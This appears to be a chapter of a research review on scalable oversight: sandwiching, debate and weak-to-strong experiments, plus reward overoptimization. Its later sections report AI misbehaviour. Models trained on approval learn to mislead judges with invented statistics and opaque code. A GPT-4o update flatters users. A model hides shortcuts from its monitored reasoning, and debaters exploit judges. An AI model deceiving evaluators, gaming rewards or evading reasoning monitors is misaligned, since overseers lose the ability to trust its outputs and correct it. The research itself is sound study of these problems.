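Bowman's group at New York University tested debate with human-written arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and support it with quotations, then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story to choose between the two answers.

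The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments, and workers who said they read them did no better than those who said they ignored them.

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals because the writers in the earlier study had not replied to each other. They also chose better judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2 percent when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75 percent sure, the figures were 66.7 and 64.7 percent. Neither difference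 was statistically significant.

Poor writing doesn't easily explain the result, since two raters scored the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. The judges couldn't question the writers, and the quotations already pointed them to the relevant parts of a story they could open themselves, so debate had little left to add.

### The November 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues took up Cotra's proposal at Anthropic and described it as still untested. They divided sandwiching research into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get a model to do reliable work and revise their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then check the work. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method, and the non-experts start again.

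For medical advice, people without medical training might question a model in many ways and accept only advice that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then report how often the accepted advice was wrong. Eventually, non-experts should be able to complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt without anyone checking the result, as they would have to with a model better than every expert.

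The experiment was a much simpler version of this. Bowman and colleagues used a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had already trained with human feedback to be helpful. They hired ten people through a data-labeling company, five for each of two tasks, and analyzed the results of four in each group. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, too little time to read most of the stories.

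Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 without it. They could talk to the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation at any time, but they couldn't search the web. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right.

| Accuracy (percent) | MMLU | Five-minute QuALITY |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
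| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best condition | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four participants' combined vote, without the model | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Four participants' combined vote, with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that a reward model scored highest. For MMLU, its prompt also included five questions with their correct answers. Participants using the model still beat this performance by about ten points on both tasks, so they were not just copying its answers.

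Participants had worked out ways to check the assistant's answers. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that an earlier mistake wouldn't influence the next reply. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real. However, the assistant readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones, so it could appear to confirm a participant's misunderstanding.

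### How much of the gap the assistant closed

With the assistant, participants closed about 55 percent of the gap between unassisted participants and experts on MMLU, and about 63 percent on QuALITY. These shares follow from the table, though Bowman and colleagues did not report them. On MMLU, participants gained 18.2 points with the assistant, and the estimated gap was 32.8 points.

The estimates for experts are loose. MMLU's creators had suggested that a committee of experts might score 90 percent, but nobody had measured this. The 93.5 percent for QuALITY comes from teams of people who could read the stories without a time limit, so they had more time than the participants but not necessarily more expertise.

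Both estimates are for groups, while the 55 and 63 percent figures are for individuals. The combined votes give shares of 50 percent on MMLU and 83 percent on QuALITY. With four participants and 100 questions per condition, chance could also have moved any of these figures by several points.

The gain on QuALITY is larger but tests Cotra's idea less directly. The participants could have understood the stories given enough time to read them, much like OpenAI's labelers with whole books. On MMLU, a participant might not know enough law or physics to answer even with unlimited time. The smaller gain on MMLU is therefore more relevant to supervising a model that knows more than its evaluators.

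### Departures from Cotra's design

Cotra wanted non-experts to train the model, but the participants in 2022 couldn't change it. Bowman and colleagues thought success would be nearly as informative without retraining, because developers could later train the model on the answers people had obtained with its help. But those answers would include mistakes people had accepted from the model, which the training would reinforce.

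The researchers checked participants' choices against the answer key supplied with each set of questions, without involving experts. This was cheap and avoided disputes about grading, but it limited the experiment to questions with one agreed answer. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had probably seen many like them in training.

The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, a clear exception to Cotra's rule against expert help. Participants seem to have learned little from these answers, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of their work. But the answers still let them see which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone supervising a model on questions nobody can answer would lack this feedback when deciding whether a method is good enough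 to rely on.

The researchers excluded one participant from each task for doing too well without help. One scored 84 percent on MMLU and the other 89 percent on QuALITY, well above the model. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. There was a reason to exclude them, since sandwiching needs people who do worse than the model, but doing so also made it harder to observe cases in which the assistant didn't help. With them included, the unassisted averages would have been about 63 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on QuALITY.

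### Confident mistakes

Participants became more confident when they used the assistant. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, slightly above their accuracy of 75.4 percent. The average difference between how sure they were and how often they were right doubled from 6 to 12 points. On QuALITY it fell from 17 to 7 points, possibly because participants could check the assistant's claims against the story.

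The combined votes included many answers given with 99 percent confidence, the highest possible. On MMLU, 84 answers reached that level, but only 81 percent of them were right, so about 16 were wrong. On QuALITY, 88 percent of 89 such answers were right. Justified confidence would have meant about one error on each task.

One of the mistakes was on a question about which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian. The participant asked the assistant about the experiment in general, then started new conversations to ask whether particular styles had been the most productive. The assistant said that a democratic leader's group had done the most work and that authoritarian leadership had been the least effective, and the participant chose the democratic style. Starting new conversations can reveal that a model contradicts itself, but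 here the assistant was wrong about authoritarian leadership in the same direction each time.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that their method wasn't reliable enough for high-stakes use. They presented it as a simple baseline and expected techniques such as debate to improve on it. The experiment used only one model, so it didn't test whether people can use one generation of AI to align the next.

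### 2023: Debaters who could answer each other

The New York group returned to debate with a better design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 19 people at the university, including 12 from its debate team. Two debaters read a QuALITY story and argued for different answers. The judge could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had checked. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but lost points for each extra round.

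The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case for RLHF, where evaluators can't tell true answers from false ones.

Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted that answer 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant that an opposing debater could have supplied. Honest debaters most often erred by overlooking useful evidence, a mistake that might become rarer as debaters improved.

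Michael and colleagues called their 2023 experiment a variant of sandwiching, with human debaters standing in for future AI. Its results don't directly contradict the failures of 2022, because the experiments differed. Parrish and colleagues had asked whether arguments helped people who could look at the story and its key quotations. The 2023 judges depended on the debaters for everything they learned, and the experiment compared debate with advice from a consultant who was often lying. It also let the judge ask questions and the debaters respond.

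When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies. GPT-4 repeated itself, gave little evidence and was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended the right one (74 percent). This made consultancy with GPT-4 look safer than consultancy with a skilled person.

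### 2024: More persuasive models

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, write 16 versions of each argument, and another model then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. The judges again answered QuALITY questions without access to the stories, this time choosing between two options.

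Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent after a debate. Language-model judges reached at best 48, 54 and 76 percent in the same conditions. The stronger model and the selection for persuasiveness probably explain much of the difference from the GPT-4 results of 2023. The researchers also trained their human judges and kept only 21 of the 30, which may have contributed.

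The researchers also varied how strongly they selected for persuasiveness, which they measured by how often a judge chose the side a model was defending, whether or not that side was right. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

The experiment with a consultant is a small, controlled case of measurement-limited failure. The judge's approval was a proxy for a correct judgment, and optimizing for approval made a correct judgment harder to reach. Adding an opponent reversed the effect. But the researchers only selected among arguments that existing models had written, and a model trained for a long time to win debates might find ways to persuade judges that didn't appear in those samples.

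### When the judge has the same information

In Khan's study, only the debaters knew what was in the story, so a verified quotation could often settle a dispute. A highly capable AI might instead be better than its supervisor at mathematics or logic, with no text to quote. To cover more kinds of advantage, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and models of equal or lower ability judged. Shah, who had discussed Part I with Christiano in 2019, was a co-author.

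Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. Kenton and colleagues considered the comparison with an unassisted judge more demanding. Debate also beat the unassisted judge when debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, as Khan and colleagues had found. On tasks where everyone had the same information, including mathematics, logic and difficult science questions, debate gave little or no advantage. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the judge models may have done poorly because developers train models to answer questions, not to weigh debates.

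They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. The judge was as likely to believe a consultant who chose the wrong answer as one who chose the right answer, so training on these judgments could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When one side of a debate could choose its answer, judges were better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

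In one form of consultancy, the consultant model chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues likened this to the chats in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, where the assistant also chose its own answer. The human participants in that experiment beat the assistant by about ten points, so they must have resisted some of its mistakes. The judge models in 2024 couldn't do this, which is a reason not to assume that models can stand in for people in these experiments.

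Part of debate's advantage comes from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that, with a model trained to win debates, the judge was right on hard questions 65.7 percent of the time after a debate and 56.7 percent after hearing one consultant. When the judge read separate cases for both answers, with no replies between them, accuracy was 62.0 percent, so more than half of the nine-point advantage didn't depend on the two sides answering each other.

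### 2026: Judges who start with the wrong belief

People evaluating advice about science or policy often start with an opinion, which judges of debates about unfamiliar stories rarely have. *Confirmation bias* (2025) builds on the 2022 sandwiching experiment with two studies under more realistic assumptions, and treats people's tendency to favor what they already believe as a challenge for scalable oversight.

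In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange involving the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

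Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only about eight points above that level. Khan's judges had reached 88 percent, but they had training and verified quotations. The 2026 judges had to decide which of two confident accounts of an unfamiliar technology to believe.

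The researchers also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, to see whether a corrected belief would carry over. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. Carro and colleagues said the benefit transferred, but the difference was not statistically significant. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best human result, an increase in accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

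Language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Putting several models on a panel didn't reliably help. On panels made up of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. This pattern reversed on panels of different models.

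The results for human and AI judges thus differ from those of 2024, when debate helped both on QuALITY. One difference is that the 2026 model judges already answered most questions correctly on their own. Another may be how much better the debaters were than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

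But a very large difference in ability causes problems too. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared oversight in four games, including debate and the social deduction game Mafia. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two AI experts cooperate to find the simplest disagreement that can be checked. It reports better results than debate, especially for judges much weaker than the experts.

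Most of these experiments measured whether debate improved a judgment, not what a model would learn from many such judgments. By 2026, researchers had begun to test training directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human evaluator. One model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge decides. This training led to less reward hacking than the standard method. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026), in a separate experiment on mathematics, found that debate training improved accuracy but that debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

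### Weak models as supervisors

Debate tries to improve the supervisor's judgments. The OpenAI team that Leike and Sutskever led instead studied how well a strong model could do when it trained on judgments that remained poor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the non-expert, as in artificial sandwiching.

The experiment had three steps:

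1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it answer new questions, making its usual mistakes.
2. Train a much larger model on the small model's answers.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

The result is the share of the gap that the larger model recovers despite its poor supervision:

share recovered = (accuracy after step 2 − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy after step 3 − small model's accuracy).

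If the small model scores 60 percent, the larger model scores 75 percent after training on the small model's answers, and a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers scores 90 percent, the share of the gap recovered is one half. A larger model that only copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of the gap.

The larger models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of questions about language, ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The researchers then changed the training to reward the larger model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

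Results were less encouraging on other tasks. On chess puzzles, a student with a very weak supervisor recovered almost nothing, but it did better when the researchers trained a series of models of increasing size, each supervising the next. On predicting which of ChatGPT's responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. Reward models do this job in RLHF, so the method worked worst on the task closest to how companies align their models.

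Some students also got worse as training continued, because they began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues connected this with the "human simulator" in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". They warned that future models might imitate their supervisors' mistakes more easily, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may predict human errors much more easily than a small model's errors. The strong models had also learned from text in which people did these tasks well, but there may be no human writing that contains what a superhuman model knows.

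Burns and colleagues compared their design with sandwiching. In both, researchers' knowledge of the right answers can influence which method they choose. The OpenAI researchers repeatedly checked results against correct answers while developing their methods, but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later testing.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. It concludes that the weak model must generalize well and estimate its own uncertainty realistically, and that the strong model should not train on the weak model's answers for too long. The requirement about uncertainty is a problem for human supervisors, since participants in the 2022 experiment were often almost certain of wrong answers.

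### Work without an agreed answer

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure success. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching design to a less clearly defined task. A model writes a document setting out what a piece of software should do, for a non-expert user who can't fully describe the software or check the technical details. The aim is for the document to match the user's intentions as closely under the non-expert's supervision as it would under an expert's. This task is closer to Wentworth's example of the business owner who needs a contract.

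Dividing such work into smaller questions doesn't always produce questions that people can answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts might disagree about this even if they agreed on every detail of the experiment. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all assume that someone can eventually judge each part clearly and correctly. Dividing the work can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the remaining disagreements limit how reliable the final answer can be.

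AI companies don't appear to have adopted these methods as their normal way of supervising models. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* noted progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading company using such a protocol in production. Companies don't publish everything they do, so this is weaker evidence about their internal work.

### Whether experts still do better than the models

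The 2022 experiment worked as a sandwiching test because the assistant, even in its best condition, scored clearly below the estimates for experts. By the 2024 debate experiments, there was no longer a clear human advantage on QuALITY. A model that could read the whole story answered 92.5 percent of hard questions correctly, choosing between two options. Khan and colleagues cited 89 percent for people who had read the stories, but the comparison is rough because those people chose among four options and some of their questions were more ambiguous.

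The 90 percent figure for experts on MMLU was estimated rather than measured, so it can't establish when a model has overtaken them. Models have improved greatly since 2022, and the same experiment might have a different result with a current model. Participants could raise the score of an assistant that made many mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning by ten points, but a non-expert who overruled a much more accurate model might be wrong more often than right. Researchers planning a new sandwiching experiment therefore first have to find a task at which experts are still better than the model. If no such task exists, nobody can grade the result, which *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies as a basic difficulty of scalable oversight.

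One partial solution relies on experts who can rule out wrong answers without knowing the right one. A heart specialist might be unable to diagnose a patient whose symptoms span several specialties, but be sure that the cause isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to train a model and estimate its accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model answers wrongly, there is a one-in-three chance that the expert ruled out its answer. So if experts rule out the model's answer on 10 percent of questions, the model is probably wrong on about 30 percent.

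This estimates how often the model is wrong without anyone having to know any correct answers. But the estimate depends on which wrong options the experts rule out. If they reliably reject the obvious mistakes and leave the plausible ones, a model that makes only plausible mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

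## After 2022: Whether AI systems came to optimize what people can measure

From late 2022 on, researchers ran more experiments in which they optimized models against imperfect judgments and then checked the results against a more reliable standard. The evidence concerns three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that optimizing a learned reward eventually lowers real quality, that training on approval makes errors more convincing, and that AI advances faster where success is easy to check.

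### Optimizing a learned reward

OpenAI's 2020 summaries got worse when a model optimized the reward model's score too hard, but the researchers needed new human ratings for every point on that curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

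1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to users' requests, and the gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained other reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion.
3. They optimized a language model for a proxy's score. They used either reinforcement learning or "best-of-n" sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one.
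4. They scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the language model from its starting point. They used the average value of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], the quantity that OpenAI had penalized in 2020, and called its square root d. The gain in gold score was then close to

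- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 responses. The gain is gone by d = 4, but getting there would mean choosing among about 24 million responses. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, because each training step builds on the one before.

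The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In 2020, OpenAI had relied on a penalty for drifting from the original model. Here, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the quality a model could reach at a given distance from the original, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

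They also estimated the value of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If developers split the same distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final score rises by βd log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This result is calculated from the fitted curve and assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

The falling curves don't fit the mild form of Goodhart's law, in which stronger optimization always helps a little. Gao and colleagues thought the curves fell mainly because optimization produced responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

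Because the gold model was right by definition, the experiment left out cases in which human labelers are wrong. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. They cited the 2017 robot hand as an example of such errors and mentioned recursive reward modeling as a way to reduce them. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

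### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't help and may have made the problem worse.

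Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the benefits of more human feedback, the obvious remedy, shrink quickly. They repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the amount of best-of-n sampling that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, raising the peak again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits almost as well and gives 150 million, still 500 times the most they used.

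Their theory explains why. A limited number of comparisons gives only limited information about which responses are best, so developers should optimize further only as they collect more data. Increasing optimization too slowly misses some possible improvement, and increasing it too fast risks optimizing for the proxy's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues didn't test the formula on human preferences or on a model trained by reinforcement learning.

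Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every response one point too high. The proxy still ranks the responses perfectly, so choosing the one with the highest score does no harm. Depending on the proxy's errors, quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

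*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about law. Its proxy score rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It missed 141 questions that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

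Average quality can also hide a failure. In the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (2026), the robots succeeded at their tasks more often as training went on, but they made one specific kind of mistake more often too, which a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed.

The claim holds as a tendency in many settings and with several training methods. But optimizing the proxy improves real quality up to a peak, and a developer who can measure real quality can stop near it. The danger is greatest where nobody has the equivalent of a gold model to measure real quality.

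### Training that made errors more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the case Gao and colleagues had left out. They trained language models with ordinary methods, then asked people to judge the results on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. They were testing whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody intended it to, whereas earlier studies of misleading AI had usually told or trained the model to deceive.

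One task used questions about the QuALITY stories, each reduced to two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments from Khan's debate study and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. The other task was to write short programs. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They had noticed in a pilot study that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests.

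The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer, during which they could read the story, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

| Percent, before → after training | Questions, debate-study reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
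|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the debate-study reward, people did worse than chance when judging the trained model's answers.

The trained models argued more consistently than the untrained model, which was more likely to start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained models' invented evidence was also more believable. In one example, a trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs that trained models wrote were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more complicated logic, so people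 had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. Incorrect programs often passed all of these tests, although the model had never seen them.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being careless. Most individual judges got worse, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Models rewarded for being correct instead became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the likely cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

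Both models in the experiment were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and judges had only three minutes to check a claim against a long story. The programming model trained on an imitation of human checking, not on human approval itself, and Wen and colleagues didn't study how more capable judges would do. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence that training on approval can damage the judgments it relies on. The researchers cited "What failure looks like" for the worry that people might wrongly believe they are in control, but they tested only the judgments of individuals.

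They also tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at detecting when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. A model can learn to write convincing mistakes without showing any of the internal signs that researchers have found in models trained to deceive.

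### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

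The update had also scored well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to rely on the evaluation scores and trial results. It later said that this was the wrong decision and that it would block future releases over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

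This was a failure of measurement in a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and it happened for roughly the reasons the earlier warnings gave. However, OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes. The flattery was also obvious enough that users complained within days, and the company could restore the previous version, but in the cases Wen and colleagues studied, people who saw a convincing wrong answer had no reason to complain.

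### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. The reasoning is a useful measurement as long as training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google that accidentally created this incentive, because a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

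Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

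If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

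The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. It does not show that the model meant to hide anything, since training could have discouraged certain words without affecting the behavior they described. Either way, people relying on the reasoning could miss that behavior. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Tasks with and without a quick check

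Christiano had expected machine learning to be most useful for goals that people can measure quickly, and much of the recent evidence fits this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI had improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that there was a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

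Ease of checking could plausibly explain such a gap. A program can check millions of proofs or pieces of code and reward a model for each correct one, while an expert may need hours to review a single research paper. But open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier, which could make them harder for AI even if they could be scored quickly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare tasks of similar length and difficulty that differ mainly in how easily people can check them.

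The rejected papers also can't show whether the gap is growing, because that requires repeated measurements. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run the tests regularly with newer models. The agents failed at a task that was hard to score automatically, but they didn't fool the reviewers with work that only looked good, which is the outcome Christiano and Wentworth had feared.

Mathematics is the opposite case, because AI can now solve major open problems and a computer can often check the proofs. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accepted that AI had become this capable, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

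The proxy used to work because people rarely solved a famous problem without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it was clear enough for a textbook, and this work also trained students. If companies announce AI solutions in quick succession, with no time for a proper explanation, the number of solved problems can grow without anyone understanding more. The declaration warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could even destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

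This differs from the other cases because the proofs are correct. The legal model's answers only looked right, but a checked proof settles its problem. Mathematicians may still lose something that used to come with a proof without anyone having to ask for it. The medalists also blamed the choices of companies, not the goals of an AI system. They saw the same pattern in other creative and scientific work, which brings them close to Christiano's argument, although the declaration doesn't mention it.

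The declaration includes no measurement showing that understanding has declined, and not all mathematicians agree with it. The medalist Timothy Gowers published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He thought communities of mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs as they had interpreted that one.

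Both sides could be right about different periods. Mathematicians may eventually understand the AI proofs, as Nguyen expects, but only if enough people still have the training and motivation to do so.

### Repairs, and control over society

People found and fixed several of these failures. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Google noticed that the model's reasoning had stopped matching its behavior. AI can also improve human judgment. AI-written critiques helped OpenAI's labelers find more flaws, and a chat assistant helped non-experts answer difficult questions. Developers who train models on human approval can therefore use evaluators who have AI assistance and more than three minutes to judge.

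It is unclear how reassuring these repairs should be, since a list of corrected failures gives little evidence of how many remain unnoticed. Both Christiano and his critics would also have predicted that early repairs would work.

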